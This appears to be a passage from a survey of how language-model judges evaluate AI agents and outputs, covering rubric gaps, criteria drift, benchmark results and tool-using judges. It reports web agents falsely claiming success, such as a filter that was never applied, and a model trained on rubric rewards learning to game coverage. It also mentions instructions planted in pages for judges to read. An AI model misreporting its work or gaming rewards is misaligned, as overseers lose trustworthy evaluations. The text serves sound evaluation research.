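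Later results were mixed. With Llama agents, 2 of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong destination. In November 2026 Rodrigues ran 40 new trials per condition with two Claude models as judges. Broadcasting lowered the assertion score by 0.0505 when an error counted only if both judges saw it, but raised it by 0.0161 (0.0024 to 0.0299) when an error counted if either judge saw it. Rodrigues also had the two models re-label the older outputs under six versions of the prompt. Assertions increased in one of the twelve combinations of judge and prompt, by 0.0246. Some of the others are hard to interpret because one judge's replies often hit a length limit, and the analysis counted the missing labels as no error.

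The agents' prompts had told them to flag discrepancies, which might explain the reports. Rodrigues removed those instructions in some of the new trials, and mentions still rose, by 0.1161 on the stricter count. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, broadcasting lowered the assertion score from 0.156 to 0.018 and raised mentions by 0.228, with 16 trials per condition.

Across all these runs, any increase in false assertions is at most a few hundredths, whereas the original score suggested a quarter. The large contamination effect has disappeared, but a small one remains possible, and whether it is positive or negative depends on the judge. No person has confirmed the labels yet. Rodrigues set aside 120 outputs for a human annotator before the re-scoring began, but those labels are still pending, so the evidence against the first judge has so far come from other model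 judges that were given a better question.

### An ordering agent with three things to score

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a judge whose criteria left out half of what went wrong, whereas the judge in Rodrigues's study had a criterion that was too broad. They studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. Customers can change their cart over several messages, and the agent must get explicit confirmation before it places the order.

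A model judge graded test conversations on three criteria: intent (roughly, whether the agent dealt with what the customer wanted), brand voice and personalization. It marked each criterion pass or fail, gave a reason, and could add a free-text note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate gave each conversation the verdict that could block a release. Human reviewers read the full transcripts and the agent's tool calls.

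In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problem patterns, two of which the automated system had caught (22%, confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a second batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate caught none. The paper credits the gate with the two catches in the first batch. But the conversation numbers suggest that the first batch is part of the second, where the gate did not fail any conversations, so the two catches more likely came from a separate log of low rubric scores.

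Across all batches, the reviewers established 30 patterns. The rubric had no criterion for 15 of them: eight about keeping track of the cart and the order, three about guardrails such as confirmation, two about recovering after a misunderstanding, and two about safety. In one test conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm anyway. A safe agent would first check the drinks in the cart against the allergy. No criterion covered that, and the case was logged under "brand voice".

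### What the judge noted, what the rubric recorded and what the gate used

A result of 0 out of 23 looks like a judge that can't see the defects. The logs from 220 conversations suggest a different explanation. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them, and Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword:

| Subject of the note | Notes | Filed under brand voice | Failed by the gate |
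|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation or other guardrail | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Cart or order state | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Knowledge or tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tone or voice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about confirmation or the cart under "brand voice". It had described something like a skipped confirmation, but it could only score intent, brand voice or personalization. Anyone reading the totals would have concluded that the agent had a problem with its tone. A judge with better reasoning would still have lacked the right category.

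The gate passed everything because it checked only whether the agent had crashed, returned no response or broken a fixed rule written into the test code. It didn't use the rubric scores, so even a complete rubric and a perfect judge would have blocked nothing. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, and in every case the agent had returned no response.

The figure of 0 out of 23 therefore measures how the developers connected the system, not how well the judge recognises defects. Zhang and colleagues believe that the judge usually recognised them, but they did not match its notes to the defects that reviewers had confirmed. They also report that two annotators read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output and found defects in 15 and 9 of them respectively. Together they flagged 16 different conversations (20%), whereas the judge wrote notes on 57% of its conversations.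 The samples may differ, and the annotators certainly missed some defects, but a gap this large suggests that many of the notes were false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding criteria for order state, guardrails, recovery and safety, and letting a failure on any of them block a release. They have not tested this change. They expect that new criteria alone would mostly correct how the judge files the defects it notices, because finding many defects also requires a record of the cart across several turns. If the judge suspects bugs as readily as it seems to in its notes, the gate could block many sound conversations, so someone should check its precision first.

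The catch rates shouldn't be applied to other products, because all the data come from one agent, the test conversations over-represent difficult orders, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. The finding about the gate is more reliable, since it comes from the code and logs and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a transcript.

### Criteria change as people read outputs

Perhaps the developers of the ordering agent should have thought harder before writing the rubric, but people often don't know what they want to check until they have read some outputs. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine experienced developers grade the work of GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date.

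The model had to choose up to three well-known entities from a tweet and describe each in one sentence. Nine developers marked outputs as good or bad while a tool called EvalGen drafted checks to match their grades. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by rejecting any answer with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another developer noticed that some answers turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether a ban on hashtags covered that.

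Developers need criteria to grade outputs, but can't find those criteria without grading some first. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve this, because the developers they studied kept adjusting their criteria to what the model happened to produce. The study had only nine participants, in sessions of about an hour, so it can't show how common this drift is, but its examples make it easy to believe that it happens.

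Changing a rubric after seeing outputs doesn't always improve it. Adding a criterion for confirmation after reading a transcript in which the agent skipped it fixes an omission, but relaxing "all proper nouns" to "most" because the model rarely manages "all" may only lower the standard to fit the system. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this doubt about its own results. When participants reviewed outputs, some of their earlier themes became less common, possibly because the concrete examples narrowed their attention. Language models that wrote criteria after seeing outputs showed a similar tendency. It seems sensible to keep the criteria written before anyone saw an output and to record a reason for each later change.

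Newer methods try to accommodate drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria from outputs instead of asking users to state them in advance. The paper also notes that, unlike the items in a simple checklist, criteria used to produce a score must combine into rules that account for every input, and those rules grow more complicated as the inputs become more varied.

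Standards can also shift over months while the written criteria stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and can vote that both are bad. The analysis used only pairs of models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% overall, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so changes in who voted don't fully explain the trend. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

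The votes had no written rubric. The data also don't include the text of the prompts, so harder questions may explain part of the rise despite the study's controls for difficulty. Even so, "acceptable" probably meant something slightly different in a 2023 label than it did a year later. A judge tuned to the older labels would keep applying the older standard.

One remedy is to have people re-grade some fixed outputs each time. Chen and colleagues used other models' pairs to estimate the monthly drift and subtracted it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) made a similar correction to ratings of research ideas. It measured how much each participant's rating of a control idea changed between two rounds, then subtracted that change from the person's later ratings of AI-written ideas.

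### The case for itemised rubrics written by experts

A defender of model judges can reply that these problems call for better rubrics, with experts writing detailed checklists so that little depends on how the judge interprets a word like "voice". Rodrigues fixed the measurement with four careful definitions, and the ordering agent plainly needed more than three criteria. Recent evidence supports much of this view.

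*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one often looked better, for example because it was longer or more neatly formatted. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each task from the instructions alone. The criteria included requirements that the instructions only implied, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people. Judges picked the better answer about 27 percentage points more often with these rubrics than with rubrics that models had written for themselves. Giving the models more computation to write their rubrics didn't close the gap.

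The effect is large, and it shows that the difficulty lies in deciding what to check. The comparison probably favors the human rubrics somewhat, since people also supplied the preferences that served as the right answers. The researchers also kept only criteria the annotators agreed on and tried the rubrics on other answers before using them, which is more care than most developers can take.

EvalGen gives a smaller and older example. When the task was writing product descriptions, four checks based on criteria that a person had selected caught 73% of the bad outputs, while a fully automatic system's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On a second task, extracting information from medical calls, both caught only 33% of the bad outputs.

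Narrow criteria also make grading more consistent. *PRBench* (2025) had models and experts decide whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion in an expert rubric. The best model judges reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, and two experts reached 0.589 with each other. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which has 2,593 criteria for research reports, the agreement between judges and people was between 0.72 and 0.76 on yes-or-no verdicts. It fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when graders could give partial credit. (The measure here is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible verdict and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score.)

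These two studies test whether a judge can apply existing criteria, but not whether the rubric is complete. A judge and an expert can agree on every item in a rubric even when the answer contains a serious error that no item covers.

Clearer wording has a similar limit, since it can evidently make a rubric easier to apply without making it a better description of what people want. When *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified existing rubrics without using human labels, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with people.

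### What expert rubrics still miss

Medicine has some of the most careful rubrics available. For HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, clinicians wrote separate criteria for each question. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether grading with such rubrics catches a known error. The HealthBench questions they sampled had more than eleven criteria each on average. They had one model answer questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, and a second model insert a single mistake, such as a wrong dose, into each answer without changing the rest. Clinical reviewers read 117 of the HealthBench pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the mistake would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

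Each benchmark's own grader then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. The result is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting a tie as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{pairs}}$$

A rubric that always preferred the original would score 1, and one that couldn't tell the versions apart would score 0.5. HealthBench scored highest of the three, at 0.599. Ties were the most common outcome on every benchmark, and that remained true when the researchers replaced the HealthBench grader with Gemini 3.1 Pro and then with GLM 5.2. A better grader doesn't help much if no criterion concerns the fact that changed.

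The rubrics detected dosage errors poorly, even though the reviewers agreed strongly that a wrong dose could change a patient's care. A criterion such as "the answer recommends paracetamol", for example, is also met by an answer that recommends a hundred times the safe dose. To catch the error, the rubric's author would have had to write down the correct dose, along with every other number an answer might contain.

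Longer rubrics help only if the extra criteria check the right facts. In a separate test with rubrics built from known answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific medical facts. On the hardest errors, ties rose from 3.6% to 39% and the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662. In another test, they added a criterion for each type of error they had planted. The grader then caught 90.6% of fabricated citations, but it also flagged many real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

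The mistakes in this study were artificial, and models may make different ones in practice. Nobody verified the original answers, so some could have contained errors too, which would make the rubrics look worse than they are. Neither limitation seems likely to explain why so many pairs tied.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that expert rubrics can rank documents poorly even when experts do the grading. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents for 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers graded them, either by scoring each document with a rubric written by legal experts or by choosing the better of two. The rankings from the choices correlated with the intended levels at 0.908 on average, compared with 0.150 for the rankings from the rubrics. When documents from different quality levels were compared on each criterion, they received the same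 score about three quarters of the time, which suggests that most criteria didn't measure what separated a good document from a better one.

The difference is smaller for single judgments. The lawyers favoured the document of intended higher quality in 66.9% of direct comparisons and 54.2% of comparisons based on rubric scores. The documents intended to be better were usually longer, and under one set of assumptions, about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for them was associated with length. The prompts also defined quality by traits such as depth, nuance and a willingness to take a position, which the rubrics' authors may not have meant to measure. The study therefore shows a mismatch between these rubrics and this definition of quality, but not that direct comparison is generally more valid. A lawyer's preference for one document also doesn't show whether either is legally correct.

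A rubric's omissions do more harm when its score serves as a reward in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, with a strong judge applying a rubric. Afterwards, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without one preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance or factual drift, so the model learned to cover everything.

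*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal for clinical consultations. For dialogue and writing, however, both of its judges preferred the trained model even without a rubric, and for science they disagreed. Whether rubric rewards make answers worse therefore seems to depend on which criteria the rubric contains. The verdicts without a rubric also came from models, so they don't establish which answers a doctor would prefer.

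### Finding the missing criterion

Some omissions are visible before anyone runs a judge. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends that developers write down the concept they want to measure, the criteria that stand in for it, and the limits of those criteria. In Rodrigues's study, doing this would have put "wrong values that an agent asserts" next to "any incompatible statement", and a careful reader might have noticed that the two differ.

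Other omissions show up only when someone compares outputs. *RubricCraft* (2026) applies a rubric to several varied attempts at the same task and looks for differences that no criterion registers. In its example, two attempts put the right totals into a spreadsheet. One uses formulas, so the totals update when the data change, and the other contains pasted-in numbers that will go out of date. Both attempts pass every criterion, so the rubric needs another one to distinguish them.

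A surprising score doesn't always mean the rubric is wrong, though. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes four Django patches that make the same effective change to a default setting and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. No new criterion would fix that, because the judge gave different verdicts on equivalent code. In other cases the rubric omits a requirement of the task, and a patch that violates it loses no points even if every verdict is right. Someone has to read the patch, the task and the verdicts together to know which kind of error occurred.

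Comparing attempts also can't reveal a mistake they all share, such as relying on the same outdated database description. An open field for other defects, like the ordering agent's bug notes, lets the judge record a problem that the rubric's author didn't foresee. The field helps only if people read the notes, and they also need to read some of the outputs that passed without a note.

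## What the judge can see and what it can work out

A judge may be unable to apply even a well-chosen criterion. Suppose a developer asks whether the migration script in Khan's Django example matches the current database description. The judge can't tell if it receives the script without the description. The full record of all four agents contains both, but the judge must connect two passages that may be thousands of words apart. It must also know which commands belong to PostgreSQL and which to SQLite, or it can miss the conflict. Adding the description to the prompt supplies the missing evidence, but if the judge can't interpret the commands, the developer needs to provide a reference answer or use a more capable model.

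### When the judge relies on the agent's own account

Web agents give simple examples of missing evidence. The judges that Lù and colleagues tested in AgentRewardBench read the agent's actions and reasoning, and usually saw the last web page it reached as a screenshot or a text outline of its structure. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent never managed to apply a search filter despite several attempts, but it reported success, and the judge repeated that report in its explanation.

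The judge made some errors even though the record contained the evidence it needed. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped there, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

No judge in the study reached a precision of 70% on success, so at least three in ten of the runs that any judge accepted were failures according to the experts. The benchmarks' fixed rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but they missed nearly half of the successful runs. One rule rejected a sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park, because it accepted only the park's name with no other words. These errors distort the success rates of the agents, as the results on the WebArena benchmark show:

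| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated every agent's success rate, and the rules understated it. Both also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. Subtracting a fixed amount from the judge's figures wouldn't correct the ranking, because the judge overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and Llama 3.3's by only 5.

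Showing the judge the final page helped little. With neither the screenshot nor the outline, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7%. The outline raised this to 61.5%, the screenshot to 64.5%, and both together to 62.1%. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted the judge. The small differences also suggest that this judge based most of its verdicts on what the agent had written about itself. These models are now old, and newer judges probably use screenshots better, but an agent's report of success is still weak evidence that it succeeded.

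### One criterion and a long record

Newer judges do much better on narrower questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 checks. In each check, the judge decides whether one output satisfies one criterion. Two groups of people labelled every check independently, and the researchers settled their disagreements. The benchmark has 1,615 checks on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 on the trajectories of coding agents, which average 49,400.

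Most of the coding criteria, 698 of 843, were satisfied. A judge that always answered yes would therefore be right 83% of the time without reading anything. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on satisfied and on unsatisfied criteria:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{satisfied criteria it passed}}{\text{all satisfied criteria}} + \frac{\text{unsatisfied criteria it failed}}{\text{all unsatisfied criteria}}\right)$$

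A judge that always answers yes scores 50 on this measure, the same as one that guesses at random. The researchers calculated it for each category of criteria and then averaged the categories. They tested 18 models, five of which appear below with the two groups of people:

| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
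| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Hired annotators | 95.40 | 94.76 |
| Internal group | 93.58 | 86.24 |
| Average of the two groups | 94.49 | 90.50 |

The best judges come very close to the human average on both kinds of output. On coding, however, the two human groups scored very differently. GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group but was more than five points behind the hired annotators. The comparison also favours people slightly, because the final labels came from the same two groups. If both groups made the same mistake, it became the final label, and a judge that avoided it was marked wrong. The coding set has only 145 unsatisfied criteria, so the one-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the human average could easily be chance.

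The gap between strong and weak judges seems to widen when records are longer. Qwen3.5-27B was within five points of the best judge on research reports but more than 15 points behind on coding. Some coding criteria require the judge to check every tool call in the trajectory, along with failed attempts and later repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0 when judging whether the agent had done the requested task but only 72.1 when judging how the agent had used its tools. Similarly, the ordering agent's cart defects appeared only when someone compared several turns of the conversation.

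For research reports, the judge checks whether the report covers a criterion, which often states the required fact. The judge then has to find that fact in the report, which is easier than working out whether it is true. The score of 94.7 on research reports therefore does not mean that Gemini verified 94.7% of the facts.

RuVerBench also leaves out some of the hardest judgments of meaning. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, including those that depended on subjective preference or missing information. For example, they excluded a requirement to use the "most up-to-date" information when nothing specified the date or source. This was reasonable, since a benchmark needs labels that other people can reproduce, but developers often write criteria like these. A criterion such as "The plan is coherent" would probably need considerable rewriting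 to pass the same filter, and the benchmark's scores don't show how well a judge would apply it as written.

### Partial evidence and invented requirements

Peng and colleagues read the leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of error. Sometimes the judge accepted partial evidence. One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistic called the F-test, and industry diversification. The row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion, and Qwen3.5-27B passed it anyway. Other times the judge added a requirement. A report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public repositories, as its criterion required, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it because the report didn't call the filters a necessary mitigation.

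Some errors are closer to disagreements about what a rule is for. One criterion required the coding agent to read a file before editing it. The agent edited a file it had just created, and Gemini passed this because the agent already had the file's contents. The official label is "not satisfied", which follows the wording of the rule, though many programmers would also pass it. If a developer wants such exceptions, the criterion has to include them.

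The best judges made largely different errors. When Peng and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in pairs, the two judges' errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict, often treating optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini accepted near-matches, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge that is strict with one kind of output will be strict with another.

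The overlap is still higher than chance would produce. Suppose two judges each err on 8% of criteria, independently of each other. They would share about 4% of all the errors that either of them made. An overlap of 16% or 20% suggests that certain criteria are hard for several judges at once. A panel of different models should correct some errors, but it will miss others together. (Errors that a judge shares with the system it grades are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

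Telling a judge to be stricter doesn't always help. On coding, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose by 11.8 points when it was told to pass a criterion only if the agent had explicitly and completely satisfied it. The same instruction lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2 points.

### Several criteria per call and several votes per criterion

Sending a 50,000-token trajectory to a model once for every criterion is expensive, so developers often batch several criteria into one call. Peng and colleagues tested batching on a fifth of the benchmark with six models. On research reports, the effect ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding, every model lost accuracy with four or five criteria in a call. With four, Kimi K2.6 lost 31.3 points and Seed 2.0 Pro lost 15.7. Kimi had scored 84.3 on the full coding set, so a loss of that size would leave it only slightly better than guessing.

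The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, because a fifth of the coding set is about 170 checks, of which perhaps 30 are unsatisfied. GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call and lost 15.4 with four, a swing that is probably partly noise. But the losses at four and five criteria are too large and consistent to dismiss. A developer who wants to batch criteria for long trajectories should first compare the batched verdicts with those from separate calls.

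Voting, or taking the majority verdict of several runs, spends more computation in order to gain accuracy. If each answer is independently right with probability $p$, the majority of $k$ answers, with $k$ odd, is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

If $p$ is 0.7, three votes raise the probability of a correct verdict to 0.784 and five votes raise it to 0.837. If $p$ is 0.3, three votes lower it to 0.216 and five lower it to 0.163. Voting therefore makes verdicts more accurate on criteria the judge usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong.

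Both effects appeared in the experiment. On coding, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash by 4.3 points, and most models gained little after three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.6 points higher with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine. On 19.8% of the criteria, it gave the wrong answer more often than the right one, and its accuracy on those criteria fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. It had to reach zero because the researchers used the same nine answers to select those criteria. The decline in the overall score doesn't depend on that selection.

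### Grading every step

A judge that grades only the end of a long task can't show where the agent went wrong. In *OSWORLD-PRO*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer with its mouse and keyboard. They divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. One task starts with a spreadsheet of revenue and expenses, continues with a written summary that uses its data, and ends with a slide presentation. For every step in a run, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it.

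The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The table compares it with independent human reviewers, using macro F1 on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

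The judge recognised completed subgoals almost as well as the reviewers but did much worse on feasibility. The reviewers marked the subgoal infeasible at 15.3% of steps, compared with 5.1% for the judge. With reasoning switched off, the judge marked it infeasible at 9.7% of steps, and its feasibility score rose to 67.5. More reasoning seems to have made the judge overestimate what the agent could still achieve.

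Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility and progress are more subjective. A menu option may seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu, and a code change may add a feature but introduce a bug. But two people independently judging feasibility agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, so subjectivity can't explain most of the gap. A simpler explanation is that the annotators had more detailed instructions than the judge. Their guide explains what makes a subgoal infeasible and states that rechecking finished work doesn't count as progress. The judge's published prompt seems to ask for yes-or-no answers without including those rules. Adding them would be an easy way to find out how much of the gap comes from missing instructions.

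The weak feasibility verdicts barely affect the benchmark's main ranking, because people decided which subgoals were feasible and the judge only determined which ones the agent completed. It agreed with the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the reviewers. Comparisons of how often each model's clicks or keystrokes make progress are less reliable, since they depend on the judge's weaker answers about progress.

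The judge also handled many questions in one call, which seems to conflict with the batching results from RuVerBench. Wang and colleagues first asked about every step and subgoal separately, which could take hundreds of calls for one run. They then tried one call per step, and finally put the whole trajectory in a single call. Batching may work better here because the subgoals come in a fixed order, so identifying one helps the judge identify the next, whereas the criteria for a coding trajectory are often largely unrelated. The single call could include hundreds of screenshots, and only the GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large. What a judge can see therefore depends partly on how much data its provider allows in a request.

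### When the judge has to find the right answer itself

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studies how judges perform without criteria or subgoals that tell them what to look for. The judge receives a user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the sequence of tool calls that an agent proposed. It scores the choice of tools, their arguments, their order, and whether they cover the request, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. A program scores the same four things by comparing the calls with a known correct sequence. If the judge isn't given that sequence, it has to work out what the agent should have done.

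The benchmark has 3,808 instances at three levels of difficulty. The harder versions word the request more ambiguously but keep the same correct sequence. If $p$ is the program's score and $\ell$ is the judge's, their agreement is

$$1 - |p - \ell|$$

averaged over all scores and expressed as a percentage. Agreement fell as the requests became harder, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast when the judge had no reference. On hard requests without a reference, the six judges levelled off at 77–82% by the authors' account, whether they were small open models or leading commercial ones. Verma and colleagues conclude that the tasks impose a ceiling that a more capable judge can't overcome.

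The conclusion may be right, but the measure could produce a similar ceiling by itself. A judge that gives full marks to everything has $\ell = 1$, so its agreement is exactly $p$. If the program gives the agent's plans 80% on average, this judge reaches 80% without detecting a single error. The prompt used without references in fact told judges to start from full marks, and the results on hard requests depend much more on whose plans they graded than on which model did the grading:

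| Model that wrote the plans | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 69.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 84.6% |

This is what we would expect if the judges mostly gave full marks. To test the effect of the prompt, Verma and colleagues changed it to make half marks the starting point. Agreement rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B's plans and 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B's, but by no more than one point for the others. They take the small changes for the stronger models as evidence that difficulty is the main cause for those models.

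The measure can also penalise a judge for noticing an error. Suppose four of five calls are in the right position, so the program gives 0.8 for order. A judge that misses the mistake and gives 1 has an agreement of 0.8, while a judge that notices it and gives 0.5 has an agreement of only 0.7. The results therefore show that these judges' scores were rarely close to the program's on hard requests, but they don't show how many bad plans each judge would have caught. Recall on incorrect plans would measure this more directly.

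More computation didn't raise the plateau. Turning on step-by-step reasoning changed the agreement of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, by at most 0.3 points. A panel of all six judges reached 79.5%, about the same as the best single judge. Panels help when their members make different errors, but these judges mostly gave the same scores when they had no reference.

### How much a reference answer helps

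With a reference answer, the judge can compare two solutions instead of solving the problem itself. This was why a worked solution helped GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' maths experiment. In AgentJudgeBench, seeing the correct sequence helped QwQ-32B most when it was judging poor plans. On hard requests, the judge's agreement rose from 76.6% to 84.1% for Llama 3.1 8B's plans, but only from 79.8% to 80.5% for GPT-5.4's.

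The reference lowered two strong judges' agreement with the program, on average by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, where the judges stuck too closely to the reference and penalised other sequences that would have worked. An agent that must find a customer's address and last order, for example, can usually look up either one first. But when the plans were SmolLM3-3B's answers to hard requests, which contained more real errors, even these judges agreed with the program more when they had a reference.

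Verma and colleagues tested the anchoring explanation by giving judges a reference from a different task. On hard requests with Llama 3.3 70B's plans, Gemini's agreement was 84.6% without a reference and 78.9% with either the correct reference or the wrong one. They read this as confirmation of anchoring. However, a judge that compared each plan with an unrelated sequence should have failed almost every plan, and its agreement should have fallen far below 78.9%. The equal scores suggest instead that having any reference made Gemini stricter. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper also gives 82.2% elsewhere for what appears to be the same condition with a correct reference.

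A reference is safest when a task has only one right answer. Otherwise the prompt should explain which differences are acceptable, or the judge may make the same mistake as the rule that accepted only "Acadia National Park". The reference also has to be right. When one person checked the benchmark's scoring program on 120 hard records, they agreed with 92.7% of its scores overall but only 82.5% of its scores for arguments, partly because the program penalised extra arguments that the person accepted.

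### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge with tools can look for evidence that the developer didn't put in its prompt. It might search the web, run code, query a database or open a file. You and colleagues describe such a judge as a process that replaces the single step from $x$ and $C$ to a verdict with a series of updates:

$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The judge begins with a state $s_0$, which contains the output and any initial context. At each step it runs a check $a_t$, receives a result $o_t$, and uses the function $u$ to update its state with both. After the last step it turns the accumulated findings into a verdict $\hat{y}$. Some judges follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose each check based on the results so far.

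*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what tools add to a judge, using 155 tasks and 516 trajectories. In its opening example, an agent gives 9 August 2025 as the date of the latest version of a technical report. A judge without tools answers that it can't verify the date. A judge with a browser opens the report's page, finds that the date is 19 September, and rejects the answer.

For tasks with databases, files and office software, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the state it left. The judge could then inspect that state instead of relying on the agent's description. This addresses the problem in AgentRewardBench, where an agent could claim to have applied a filter that was never on.

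Judges with tools had an average F1 score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect. This was 0.13 higher than the average for judges without tools, but many verdicts were still wrong. Shi and colleagues had a limited budget, so they chose two relatively inexpensive models for the judges with tools, and stronger models might do better. A majority vote of six models supplied the labels for 27 search trajectories, a small part of the answer key, so some of those labels may contain errors that judges share.

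Tools seem to help less when the text already contains everything the judge needs. On three benchmarks of fixed answer pairs, You et al. found no consistent advantage for judges that carry out extra checks. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the correct answer, the best of these judges scored 66.7 and the best ordinary reasoning judge scored 67.7. Several others scored between 44 and 52. Most of the models were small, and their training differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools.

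Each extra step can also introduce an error. The judge may check the wrong claim, retrieve a weak source or misread a correct result. If a verdict depends on five steps and each is right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Later steps may catch some mistakes, but they can also build on them. You and colleagues warn that a judge's memory can carry a mistake into later steps or even later cases, and that a long list of checks may make the verdict look well supported.

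A judge with access to tools faces risks that a judge reading a fixed prompt doesn't. A web page or file may contain instructions aimed at the judge, and a careless command may change the state the judge is supposed to inspect. Shi and colleagues ran their checks in isolated copies of the environment, which protects the original data but works only for tasks that a program can replay.

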